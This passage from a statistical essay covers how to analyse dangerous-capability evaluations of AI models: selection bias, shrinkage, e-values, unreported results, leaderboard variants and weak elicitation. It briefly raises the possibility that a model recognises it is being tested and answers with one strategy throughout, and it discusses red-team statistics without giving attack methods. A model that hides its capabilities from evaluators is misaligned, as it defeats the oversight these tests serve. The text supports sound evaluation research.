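The third change is to account for errors that affect the whole suite. On a leaderboard, drawing each task together with every model's result preserves the fact that a hard task lowers all the scores at once. But drawing tasks separately for each evaluation in a suite misses the effect of a shared prompt or grader, so evaluators also need to draw from repeated runs of the whole suite.

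For the invented suite, N is 100 and m is 63. If all ten true rates are 30%, the correction averages 5.5 points and lowers the expected highest score from 37.1% to 31.5%. An ordinary bootstrap would lower it to 32.1%. In the suite with one true rate of 40%, the correction averages about 4.6 points, slightly more than the real overshoot of 3.8 points, and the corrected score averages about 36%.

The resamples also show how reliable the top ranking is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading models each ranked first in about 30% of resamples, and the third model did in 26%. If the top evaluation in a suite ranks first in only 30% of resamples, evaluators should not draw conclusions about that particular skill without testing it again.

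### Shrinking toward the suite's average

Shrinkage pulls every score toward the average of the suite, and pulls noisy scores further than precise ones. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind for decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, give the standard formula:

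shrunk score = w × score + (1 − w) × average, where w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true rates across evaluations. Suppose the true rates in a suite average 30% with a spread of 4 points, and the highest score is 39%. Then w is 16 / (16 + 21), or 0.43, and the shrunk score is 30 + 0.43 × 9, or 33.9%. This is below the alarm line of 35%.

The correction is this large because a true rate of 39% would be rare in such a suite. Most evaluations that score 39% have a true rate in the low or middle thirties and scored higher by luck. If the assumptions are right, evaluations that score 39% have an average true rate of 33.9%, even when the analyst picks one because it scored highest, so the choice requires no further correction.

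Evaluators can estimate the unknown spread of the true rates. Hull and Kolesár subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed scores, because noise makes the scores vary more than the true rates do. They applied this to estimates of how much 172 school grades in North Carolina improved their pupils' test results. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error of the elementary-school estimates by an estimated 24%.

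With only ten evaluations, the estimated spread is unreliable. If all ten true rates are equal, the calculation gives zero or a negative number about 65% of the time. Evaluators would then set the spread to zero and give every evaluation the suite's average, which is right in this case.

#### A model with one dangerous skill

In the suite where the model does have one skill, its true rate is 40% on one evaluation and 30% on the rest. Someone who assumes an average of 30% and a spread of 4 points would shrink a score of 40% to 34%. The corrected score would then be below the alarm line even though the model's true rate is above it.

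Estimating the spread from the suite makes this worse. The nine ordinary evaluations make the spread look small, and in about a third of such suites the estimate is zero or negative. In those suites, the evaluation with the dangerous skill gets the same score as the other nine, about 31%.

Hull and Kolesár prove that shrinkage gives a single estimate a larger mean squared error than the raw score exactly when the true value is more than √(2 + standard error²/spread²) spreads from the average. With these numbers, the limit is 1.82 spreads, or 7.3 points, so the raw score is more accurate on average for any evaluation with a true rate above 37.3%. Shrinkage improves the average accuracy of all ten estimates but increases the errors for outliers, and a dangerous skill may well be an outlier.

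Clinical researchers face the same trade-off when they estimate a drug's effect in different groups of patients. In simulations with 25 groups, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found that every shrinkage method had lower overall error than the raw estimates, but the raw estimates had the least bias and accurate confidence intervals. The most extreme approach gave every group the average effect. In scenarios where the effects differed between groups, its 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 2% of the time for the group with the worst coverage.

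Shrinkage is particularly likely to lower the scores of realistic attack simulations too much, because evaluators can often run them only a few times. A model that succeeds in 7 of 12 attempts scores 58%, but with the same average and spread as before, its shrunk score is 32%. The formula assumes that precise and imprecise evaluations have similar true rates, which is hard to defend if the imprecise ones are the most realistic tests in the suite.

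#### Making room for exceptions

One improvement is to shrink each score toward those of similar evaluations. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a method from survey statistics that shrinks each category's score toward the value predicted from its characteristics. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information among related subdomains but treats the larger domains as independent. Evaluators could group a cybersecurity suite the same way, so that weak results on phishing don't pull down a strong result on finding software flaws. They have to choose the groups before testing, as with routes to harm.

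Grouping doesn't help if the skill is unusual within its own group. Evaluators can then assume from the start that some evaluations may be exceptions. Suppose they expect 90% of true rates to follow the pattern above, with an average of 30% and a spread of 4 points, and the other 10% to average 50% with a spread of 10 points. A score of 39% then shrinks to about 35%, much as before, but a score of 50% shrinks only to about 49%, whereas the ordinary formula would have cut it to 39%.

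The 10% and the 50% are guesses, and scores between about 40% and 45% depend heavily on them. Evaluators should write down both guesses before testing and show how the result changes with other reasonable values.

### Comparing the remedies

The table below applies each remedy to both invented suites, with the alarm line at 35% throughout. Its figures are averages I derived from the normal approximation, not measurements.

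| Remedy | Data needed | Overshoot removed when all ten true rates are 30% | Average estimate when one true rate is 40% | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scores only | None | 41% | Overstates the top score when evaluations are close |
| Choose on half the tasks, score on the other half | Results for each task | All | 35% | Often picks the wrong evaluation, and the score is less precise |
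| Rerun the top evaluation | 100 fresh tasks | All | 37% | Retests the wrong evaluation about 28% of the time |
| Bootstrap with 63 of 100 tasks | Results for each task | 78% | 36% | Subtracts too little when evaluations are close and too much when one is ahead |
| Shrinkage with a spread of 4 points | Scores, standard errors and the spread of true rates | 57% | 35% | Hides an isolated skill |

The uncorrected score is the closest to the model's best true rate in the suite with one real skill, but the furthest from it in the suite without one. Evaluators don't know which kind of suite they have, so no calculation on the existing scores can be best in both cases. Berman and colleagues similarly found in simulations that the best method depended on the size of the gap and on which error mattered.

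Fresh tasks therefore help more than a better formula. Evaluators who can obtain 300 of them should rerun the top three evaluations and publish the original and new scores side by side. If the new scores are 31%, 40% and 29%, the evaluation that scored 40% deserves attention, but its score is again the highest of several noisy results. If all three true rates were equal, the highest new score would still be about 4 points too high on average, compared with 7 for the highest of the original ten scores.

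## Combining likelihood ratios without inflating them

Testing on new tasks is the best way to resolve a doubtful score, but evaluators often have to decide using the results they already have. Likelihood ratios are convenient for this because the ratios of independent results can be multiplied, so ratios of 2 and 3 give a combined ratio of 6. The product is correct only if the analyst includes every result.

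### Five passes and five fails

Suppose a dangerous model would pass each of ten independent evaluations with probability 0.8, and a harmless one with probability 0.4 (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a pass and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a fail.

A model passes five of the ten evaluations and fails the other five. The product of all ten ratios is 2⁵ × (1/3)⁵ = 32/243, or 0.13, so these results are 7.6 times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the analyst leaves out the failures, the product is 32, and the results would seem 32 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

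To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability of danger, the analyst needs prior odds, the odds of danger before seeing the results. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 (a 10% probability of danger), the ten results together lower the probability to 1.4%, while the five passes alone would raise it to 78%.

Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, cite the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb for judging such numbers. A value below 1 supports the null hypothesis, and one between about 32 and 100 is very strong evidence against it. Dropping the fails therefore turns support for "harmless" into very strong evidence of danger. This would often happen by luck, since a harmless model passes at least five of the ten evaluations in 37% of suites.

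### How much the best subset gains

The subset with the highest product contains every likelihood ratio above 1 and none below 1, since including a ratio below 1 would lower the product. Including a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. The highest product is therefore the result of replacing every ratio below 1 with 1 and multiplying all the ratios together.

This lets us calculate the inflation exactly. Let p₀(x) be the probability that a harmless model gets result x on one evaluation, and p₁(x) the probability that a dangerous model does.

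1. The evaluation contributes the larger of 1 and p₁(x)/p₀(x).
2. For a harmless model, the average contribution is the sum over all results of p₀(x) times that number, which is the sum of the larger of p₀(x) and p₁(x).
3. The p₀(x) add up to 1. The rest of the sum is the total amount by which p₁(x) exceeds p₀(x), over the results where it does. This amount is the total variation distance between the two distributions, d.
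4. The average contribution is therefore 1 + d. If the evaluations are independent, the average for the best subset is the product of (1 + d) over all of them.

In the example, a pass is the only result that a dangerous model is more likely to get than a harmless one, so d is 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. The average for ten evaluations is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. Without selection, a harmless model's average would be 1, so selection multiplies its average evidence of danger by about 29. Dividing the reported 32 by 29 gives 1.1, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 11%.

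Selection inflates the evidence more when the evaluations are more decisive. If a dangerous model passed each evaluation 95% of the time and a harmless one 5%, d would be 0.9, and a harmless model's likelihood ratio from the best subset would average 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The harmless model would rarely pass, but each pass would multiply the ratio by 19, and selection would leave out the fails.

The same calculation works for z-scores. Suppose a dangerous model's true score is one standard error above the alarm line on every evaluation. A z-score of z then has a likelihood ratio of e^(z − 0.5), which is above 1 when z is above 0.5. Four of the ten invented z-scores from earlier are above 0.5 (1.6, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7), and they are the same four that had the highest pooled score. The product of their likelihood ratios is 12, while the product for all ten is 0.018. Here d is 0.38, the product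 for a harmless model's best subset averages about 26, and the corrected value is 0.48.

When "dangerous" could mean many things, some analysts compare the null hypothesis with whichever meaning fits the data best. The result is called a generalised likelihood ratio, and it can exaggerate the evidence, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) discusses. An analyst who picks the best subset of evaluations does the same thing, because each subset corresponds to a different meaning of "dangerous", in which the model has the ability on those evaluations and is ordinary on the rest.

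Dividing by 29 corrects for the search, but it doesn't recover the information in the failed evaluations. If evaluators know that a dangerous model would pass each of the ten evaluations with probability 0.8, the right likelihood ratio is still 0.13, and they have no reason to search.

### Averaging over all the subsets

Evaluators may not know which evaluations are relevant. A model might be dangerous because it can find software flaws, yet score no better than a harmless model on phishing. Multiplying all ten ratios then counts its phishing failures as evidence of harmlessness.

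The analyst can average the products of all 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one as 1, instead of picking the best subset. With two ratios a and b, the four subsets have products of 1, a, b and ab. These add up to (1 + a)(1 + b), so their average is (1 + a)/2 × (1 + b)/2. With ten ratios, the average is the product of ten such factors, so calculating it takes no more work than multiplying ten numbers.

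A pass now has a likelihood ratio of (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5, and a fail has a likelihood ratio of (1 + 1/3)/2, or 2/3. The ratios for five passes and five fails multiply to 1, so the probability of danger stays at 10%.

This average is itself a likelihood ratio. It compares a harmless model with one for which each evaluation has an independent 50% chance of being relevant. The second model would pass 60% of the time, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

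Suppose a dangerous model has the relevant ability on only five of the ten evaluations, and passes four of those five and two of the others. The product of all ten ratios is 0.79, which slightly favours harmlessness, while the average over subsets is 2.25. If the evaluators had named the right five in advance, their ratio would have been 5.3. Averaging partly makes up for not knowing which evaluations matter, but knowing would give stronger evidence.

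*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives a more general version, which replaces each ratio r with 1 − λ + λr. The weight λ works like the probability that an evaluation is relevant, and evaluators have to choose it before seeing the results. If they expect only a fifth of the suite to be relevant, they can set λ to 0.2, which gives a combined ratio of 1.2 for the five passes and five fails. For these pass-or-fail evaluations, dividing the best subset's ratio by 1.4¹⁰ is the same as setting λ to 3/7.

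Vovk and Wang also cover averages over subsets of a fixed size. If evaluators think that four of the ten evaluations matter but can't say which, they can average over all 210 groups of four. Here that average is 1.25, whereas an analyst who picks four of the passes gets 16.

### Why the average is a valid e-value

The average over subsets is an e-value only if its expected value for a harmless model is at most 1. Every likelihood ratio against a single null distribution is an e-value, because its expected value for a harmless model is the sum of p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x), which is the sum of p₁(x), or 1. The term "e-value" is only a few years old, but *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) traces the idea back most of a century.

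In the example, the ratio stays valid for models weaker than the harmless one. A model that passes with probability p has an average ratio of 2p + (1 − p)/3, which is below 1 whenever p is below 0.4.

Two facts then show that the average over subsets is an e-value:

- The product of independent e-values is an e-value, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Each of the 1,024 products therefore averages at most 1.
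- The average of any e-values is an e-value. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) proves this in one line. If E₁ and E₂ each average at most 1, then wE₁ + (1 − w)E₂ averages at most w + (1 − w), which is 1.

The second fact holds without independence, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related, but the first fact requires it. Suppose the ten evaluations are so similar that a model passes either all of them or none. A harmless model then has a 40% chance of passing all ten, and when it does, the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The product's average for a harmless model is therefore about 410 instead of 1.

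The following table compares the methods. "Duplicates" are ten evaluations that always agree.

| Method | Five passes, five fails | Eight passes, two fails | Harmless average, independent evaluations | Harmless average, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all ten | 0.13 | 28 | 1 | 410 |
| Multiply the best subset | 32 | 256 | 29 | 410 |
| Best subset divided by 29 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1 | 14 |
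| Average over all subsets | 1 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| Average the ten ratios | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average in the last row is the only method in the table that is valid for duplicates. Vovk and Wang prove that when evaluators know nothing about the dependence and want to treat all results alike, the plain average is at least as high as the result of any other valid method whenever that result is more than 1. For example, dividing the highest e-value by ten is also valid, much like a Bonferroni correction, but it never gives more than the plain average.

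The drawback of this protection is that the plain average can't exceed the highest single ratio. If each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, ten passes out of ten would still average only 2, while multiplying the ratios would give 1,024. Evaluators who want strong evidence from many modest results therefore have to make at least some of those results independent.

Evaluators can combine the two methods. Suppose one grader marks five of the evaluations and another marks the other five, with separate tools and prompts. The evaluators can average the ratios within each group and multiply the two averages. With four passes in the first group and one in the second, the averages are 1.67 and 0.67, and their product is 1.1. This requires the two groups to be independent of each other, but the results within a group need not be.

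Vovk and Wang show that the product of e-values is valid without full independence, as long as each e-value averages at most 1 given the results before it. They imagine a series of laboratories, each of which makes sure that its result is valid given the earlier ones. Chi and colleagues show that products also remain valid under certain kinds of negative dependence, where a high result on one test makes high results on the others less likely. That seldom helps with a dangerous-capability suite, because a lenient grader or a good set of tools raises all the scores together.

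*Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that p-values are easy to merge when they are independent and difficult otherwise, whereas the easy case for e-values is when their dependence is unknown.

Some evaluations come only with a p-value, which the analyst can convert to an e-value. One formula from Vovk and Wang is κp^(κ − 1), where the analyst fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.012 becomes an e-value of 4.6. The largest e-value that any κ gives for this p-value is 6.9, and choosing κ after seeing the p-value would not be valid. A p-value of about 1 in 80 is therefore much weaker evidence than a likelihood ratio of 80. Chugg and colleagues advise designing an e-value for the problem instead, because converted p-values accumulate evidence slowly.

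E-values also have drawbacks. Two analysts can choose different e-values for the same data and report different amounts of evidence. E-values also give conservative bounds. A harmless model passes eight or more of the ten evaluations 1.2% of the time, but the e-value of 28 for eight passes guarantees only that this probability is at most 3.5%. And a small e-value is not always evidence of safety, since an analyst could report 1 whatever the data. The 0.13 for five passes and five fails does support "harmless", because it comes from comparing two realistic descriptions of a model.

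### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can be expensive, and evaluators would like to stop once the answer is clear. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that remains a valid e-value whenever they stop, provided they decide when to stop using only results they already have. The running product of independent likelihood ratios is one example. Wald's sequential test, described earlier for ruling a capability out, stops when this product reaches either of two limits fixed in advance. An e-process doesn't require such limits.

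Chugg and colleagues explain the guarantee as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each result, at odds that are fair if the model is harmless. No rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the gambler also has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

Suppose the evaluators run the ten evaluations in a fixed order and stop when the product reaches 20. Five passes in a row are enough, as are six passes and one fail, or eight passes and two fails. The product reaches 20 within ten evaluations for 2.7% of harmless models and 72% of dangerous ones. For about a third of dangerous models, it reaches 20 after only five evaluations.

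Stopping after five straight passes and dropping five fails from a suite of ten both give a product of 32, but the results are very different evidence. Evaluators who stop after five passes have used every result so far, and a harmless model passes the first five evaluations only 1% of the time. An analyst who drops the fails can pick passes from anywhere in the suite.

If the evaluators continue after the product reaches 32 and the model fails the next five, it falls to 0.13. They have to report 0.13 as their e-value, not the earlier high of 32. They may still say that the product once reached 32, which by Ville's inequality happens at most 1 time in 32 with a harmless model, but this is a weaker claim than an e-value of 32.

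Ordinary p-values don't allow this flexibility. Chugg and colleagues describe a clinical trial with 50 patients and a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss agrees to pay for 30 more patients. The researchers can't validly combine p-values from the two groups or recalculate one from all 80 patients, because the second group would not have existed if the first result had been different. Even if they had stopped at 50 patients, the p-value would be invalid if the boss would have paid for more after some other result. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the e-value from the first group by the e-value from the second. Evaluators who commission extra tests after a worrying result can do the same.

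Evaluators can also watch several e-processes at once. According to *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026), averaging them gives another e-process, as long as each is valid given everything the evaluators have seen so far. But calculating a separate e-value at each of several times doesn't automatically produce an e-process. Even if each e-value is valid on its own, an analyst could inflate the evidence by waiting for the largest one.

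Researchers already use e-processes to evaluate language models, though not specifically for dangerous capabilities. *CELEUS* (2026) uses one to update a confidence interval for a model's error rate as evaluators mark more answers. It chooses the most informative answers to mark and uses smaller models to estimate the rest. It reached the desired precision with 54–62% fewer marked answers than other methods, and evaluators could stop at any point without invalidating the interval.

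In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) apply the same tools to choosing a model's settings, such as its prompt. They test each candidate setting against a required standard and use e-processes to reduce the amount of labeled data they need.

### Does selection matter to a Bayesian?

A Bayesian could object that these corrections are unnecessary because Bayesian conclusions already take account of all the data, so they are the same whether the analyst chose the question in advance or after seeing the results. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) quotes a version of this argument by the statistician Philip Dawid.

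This is right for an analyst who uses all ten results. The likelihood ratio stays 0.13 however many subsets the analyst looks at afterwards. But Bayes' rule gives 32 for five passes from a suite of five, not for all ten results.

A reader who sees only a summary has to ask how probable that summary would be from each kind of model, which depends on how the analyst chose it. The reader knows that there were ten evaluations in each of these cases:

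- The analyst named five evaluations in advance and reports that the model passed all of them. The likelihood ratio is 32.
- The analyst always reports every pass and no fails, and lists five passes. The reader can infer that the model failed the other five, so the likelihood ratio is 0.13.
- The analyst always reports one pass, picked at random from however many there are. Nearly every model passes at least one of ten evaluations, so the likelihood ratio is 1.006. Taken at face value, the pass would have counted 2.

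A Bayesian reader therefore needs to allow for selection whenever the summary leaves out results. If the report also omits the number of evaluations, the reader has to guess it.

Even with all the data, the argument depends on a realistic prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, measured each with noise, and selected the 932 that stood out most. With the true distribution of effects as the prior, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, which treats enormous effects as just as plausible as tiny ones, the figure was only 65.4%. Across all 100,000 effects, the flat-prior intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time, so the problem appeared only after selection.

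This helps with a puzzle that *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) raises. When results have been selected, everyone agrees that ordinary calculations that ignore the selection are wrong. Bayesian calculations often give the same numbers, so it is unclear why they should be right. In Yekutieli's simulation, the Bayesian numbers were wrong too, because the flat prior didn't reflect that large effects are rare.

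How the data arise also matters. In another of Yekutieli's examples, students' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their test scores are ability plus noise with the same standard deviation. A college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor there should predict an ability of 0.5 for a student who scored 1, the same as without selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves this more generally for cases where selection acts on the true values and the data together.

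In Yekutieli's second case, every student scores above 0, whatever their ability, as if they could all retake the test until they did. The prediction for a score of 1 is then only 0.10, because weak students can produce such scores too. Evaluators create the same situation when they rerun a test until the model passes and record only the last attempt. Even a model that fails most of the time will eventually pass, so the recorded pass is weak evidence of its ability.

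### What a clean result shows about rare harms

A single fail in the running example is fairly informative, because a dangerous model would usually pass. Tests for rare harms are different. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the likelihood ratio of a clean result, in which none of the prompts produces a harmful answer. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company that could benefit from the paper's preference for skilled attacks over fixed lists of prompts, but the calculations are simple enough to check.

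One calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts with one that does so half as often, using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the tested model was the worse of the two would lower this to 7.9%.

The ratio is so close to 1 partly because the two harm rates are similar. But even if the better model never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59, because the worse model would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

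Clean results are more informative about common harms than rare ones. If the worse model's harm rate is 1%, and the better one's is again half that, 458 clean prompts cut the odds that the tested model is the worse one tenfold. At 0.1% it takes 4,602, and at 0.01% it takes 46,049. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The harm rates are assumptions, and they describe how often a model gives harmful answers rather than what it can do.

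No way of combining the results can make up for a lack of data. Kaur derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, and likelihood ratios show why it holds. Different sets of results can produce the same summary. The summary's likelihood ratio is the total probability of all those sets if the model is dangerous, divided by their total probability if it is harmless. This is a weighted average of the sets' own likelihood ratios, so it can't be higher than the highest or lower than the lowest.

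In the running example, the best subset's product is 32 whenever the model passes exactly five of the ten evaluations. Every such set of results has a likelihood ratio of 0.13, so the correct likelihood ratio for the statement "the best subset scored 32" is also 0.13.

New tests add information. Ten independent clean results on 520 prompts each would have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.77¹⁰, or 0.07. But prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 29% as many independent prompts. More tests may reveal even less about what a model can do if it recognises that evaluators are testing it and adopts one strategy throughout, because all the results then depend on that single decision.

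Improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful answer from a dangerous model in 90% of campaigns and from an acceptable one in 10%. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, at a harm rate of 0.1%, to provide equally strong evidence. But a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. If the team would also succeed against an acceptable model 90% of the time, its failure wouldn't help tell the two apart.

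Kaur warns against counting an attacker's prompts as separate trials when each is based on the last answer. A hundred such prompts make up one trial. A second trial requires a different attacker who starts over with no information from the first.

To use these likelihood ratios, evaluators must know how often each kind of model would pass. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model known to have the capability, and notes that the pass rate for acceptable models is even harder to establish. Evaluators need an accurate value for this second rate to avoid false alarms. If harmless models in the running example actually passed 50% of the time instead of the assumed 40%, the product of all ten ratios would average 4.7 for a harmless model instead of 1, even if the analyst reported every result.

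## Unreported results, selection toward safety and the cost of errors

All the corrections described so far depend on knowing which evaluations were run. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of evaluations, a simulated search draws one score for each, and closed testing needs the full list. The reader of a published summary often has none of this information.

### Five passes out of how many?

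Suppose a summary of the pass-or-fail example lists five passes and nothing else. As calculated earlier, the likelihood ratio is 32 if the evaluators ran only those five evaluations, and 0.13 if they ran ten and omitted five fails. The table shows the cases in between for a reader who started with a 10% probability of danger.

| Evaluations run | Fails left out | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
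|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 32 | 78% |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 54% |
| 7 | 2 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.40 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.13 | 1.4% |

Three missing fails are enough to wipe out nearly all the evidence from five passes.

A reader who doesn't know how many evaluations were run has to consider how probable the summary is for each possible total. Suppose the reader thinks five and ten evaluations are equally likely, and that the analyst would list every pass and no fails. A dangerous model would produce exactly five passes with probability 0.328 in a suite of five and 0.026 in a suite of ten. For a harmless model, the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.201. The likelihood ratio is (0.328 + 0.026) / (0.010 + 0.201), or about 1.7, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 16%.

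Averaging the two likelihood ratios directly gives 16, which is far too high because it ignores that a harmless model passes exactly five of ten evaluations quite often but hardly ever passes five out of five. Even a reader who is 90% sure that the evaluators ran only five evaluations should lower the ratio from 32 to about 10.

A list of passes without the total number of tests run is weak evidence of danger, unless the reader has good reason to think the list is complete. An exception is a pass that demonstrates the danger by itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task proves a model can do at least that much. If one of the passes was a full attack on a realistic network, failures on other tests don't weaken that evidence.

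Readers who know how many evaluations were run can still overestimate the evidence of danger if evaluators leave out attempts. Suppose evaluators ran only five evaluations but gave the model two independent attempts at each, and recorded a pass if either succeeded. A harmless model would then pass each evaluation 64% of the time instead of 40%, and a dangerous one 96% instead of 80%. Each pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and five passes together would have a ratio of 7.6. A reader who assumed one attempt per evaluation would calculate 32.

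### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model before publishing a score for one of them. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

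The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's hidden variants, so they measured the effect with their own models. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference between the two identical entries is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but publishing only the highest score turns such noise into an upward bias. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so a developer who publishes the higher of two identical entries would overstate the score by about 6 points on average, and one who publishes the best of 27 would overstate it by about 22. The 38-point gap between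 the two larger variants is harder to interpret because one of them may be the better model, in which case publishing its score would not be misleading.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant, less than half the figure for the identical entries, and scores based on fewer votes would be inflated more. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

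Arena also says the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, Arena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Collecting fresh votes is like rerunning the top evaluation on fresh tasks, but it removes all the inflation only if Arena stops counting the old votes. If the developer chose the winner using 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, the old votes are still 60% of the total, and about 7 of the 11 points of inflation remain.

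These numbers don't apply directly to a dangerous-capability suite, because the leaderboard measures what users prefer and the selection is among variants of a model. The way the selection came to light is still relevant. Outsiders could count Meta's variants because anyone can collect comparisons from the leaderboard, but they have no such way to count the evaluations that a company runs internally.

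### Selection toward safety

Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, but before a release they may prefer low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, and they can leave out passes as easily as fails. An analyst who reported only the five fails from the running example would get a likelihood ratio of 0.004, which would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 0.05%. All ten results together lower it only to 1.4%.

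Analysts can make the same mistake without hiding anything. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, companies tend to conclude that a model is probably safe if it fails a test, but if it passes, people object that the test was much easier than building a real weapon, and the company moves on to a harder one. Those objections are often reasonable, but someone who gives fails their full weight and passes none gets 0.004 from five of each, the same as the analyst who omitted the passes.

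This mistake is easier to make when a company doesn't say in advance what result would change its mind. In 2025, OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been high enough. Planned Obsolescence recommends agreeing beforehand on tests so realistic that a pass would clearly justify burdensome action. Its example is a trial in which people without training try to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with help from an AI model.

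One objection to the corrections in the earlier sections is that they guard against overstating danger, while in practice the larger errors may understate it. The evidence for this is mostly about elicitation.

### How much weak elicitation can hide

The best-known case concerns a set of cybersecurity tests published by Meta. Each test gave the model the source code of a program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, redid the tests with a debugger, a tool for browsing the code and the ability to run Python. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the tests about buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw:

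| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 |
| Meta's prompt, rerun once | 0.02 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 |
| With tools, one attempt | 0.71 |
| With tools, 10 attempts | 1.00 |

Extra attempts alone helped modestly, while tools and room to reason helped a lot. Barnett and Thiergart describe the rise as being from 5% of the flaws to 100%. But the tests give partial credit, and all of Glazunov and Brand's successes with Meta's prompt were partial.

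A score of 0.05 was not good evidence for Meta's conclusion that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence, though the conclusion may well have been right. Glazunov and Brand didn't think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous either, and wrote that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers.

Their work also contains an error in the other direction. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts, but many of these tests had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

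Other gaps are nearly as large. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. The evaluator METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, although Anthropic cautions that the scores are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, elicitation changes scores much more than switching to a newer model version does.

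AISI's more recent *More compute, more capability* varied how much computing a model could use by changing the number of tokens allowed per task. It estimated the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, AISI treats the score as a lower bound.

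AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, explains why this matters for alarm lines. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, about 5.4 in this example. The model would be well below a 20% alarm line at 2 million tokens and would cross it at about 14 million. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

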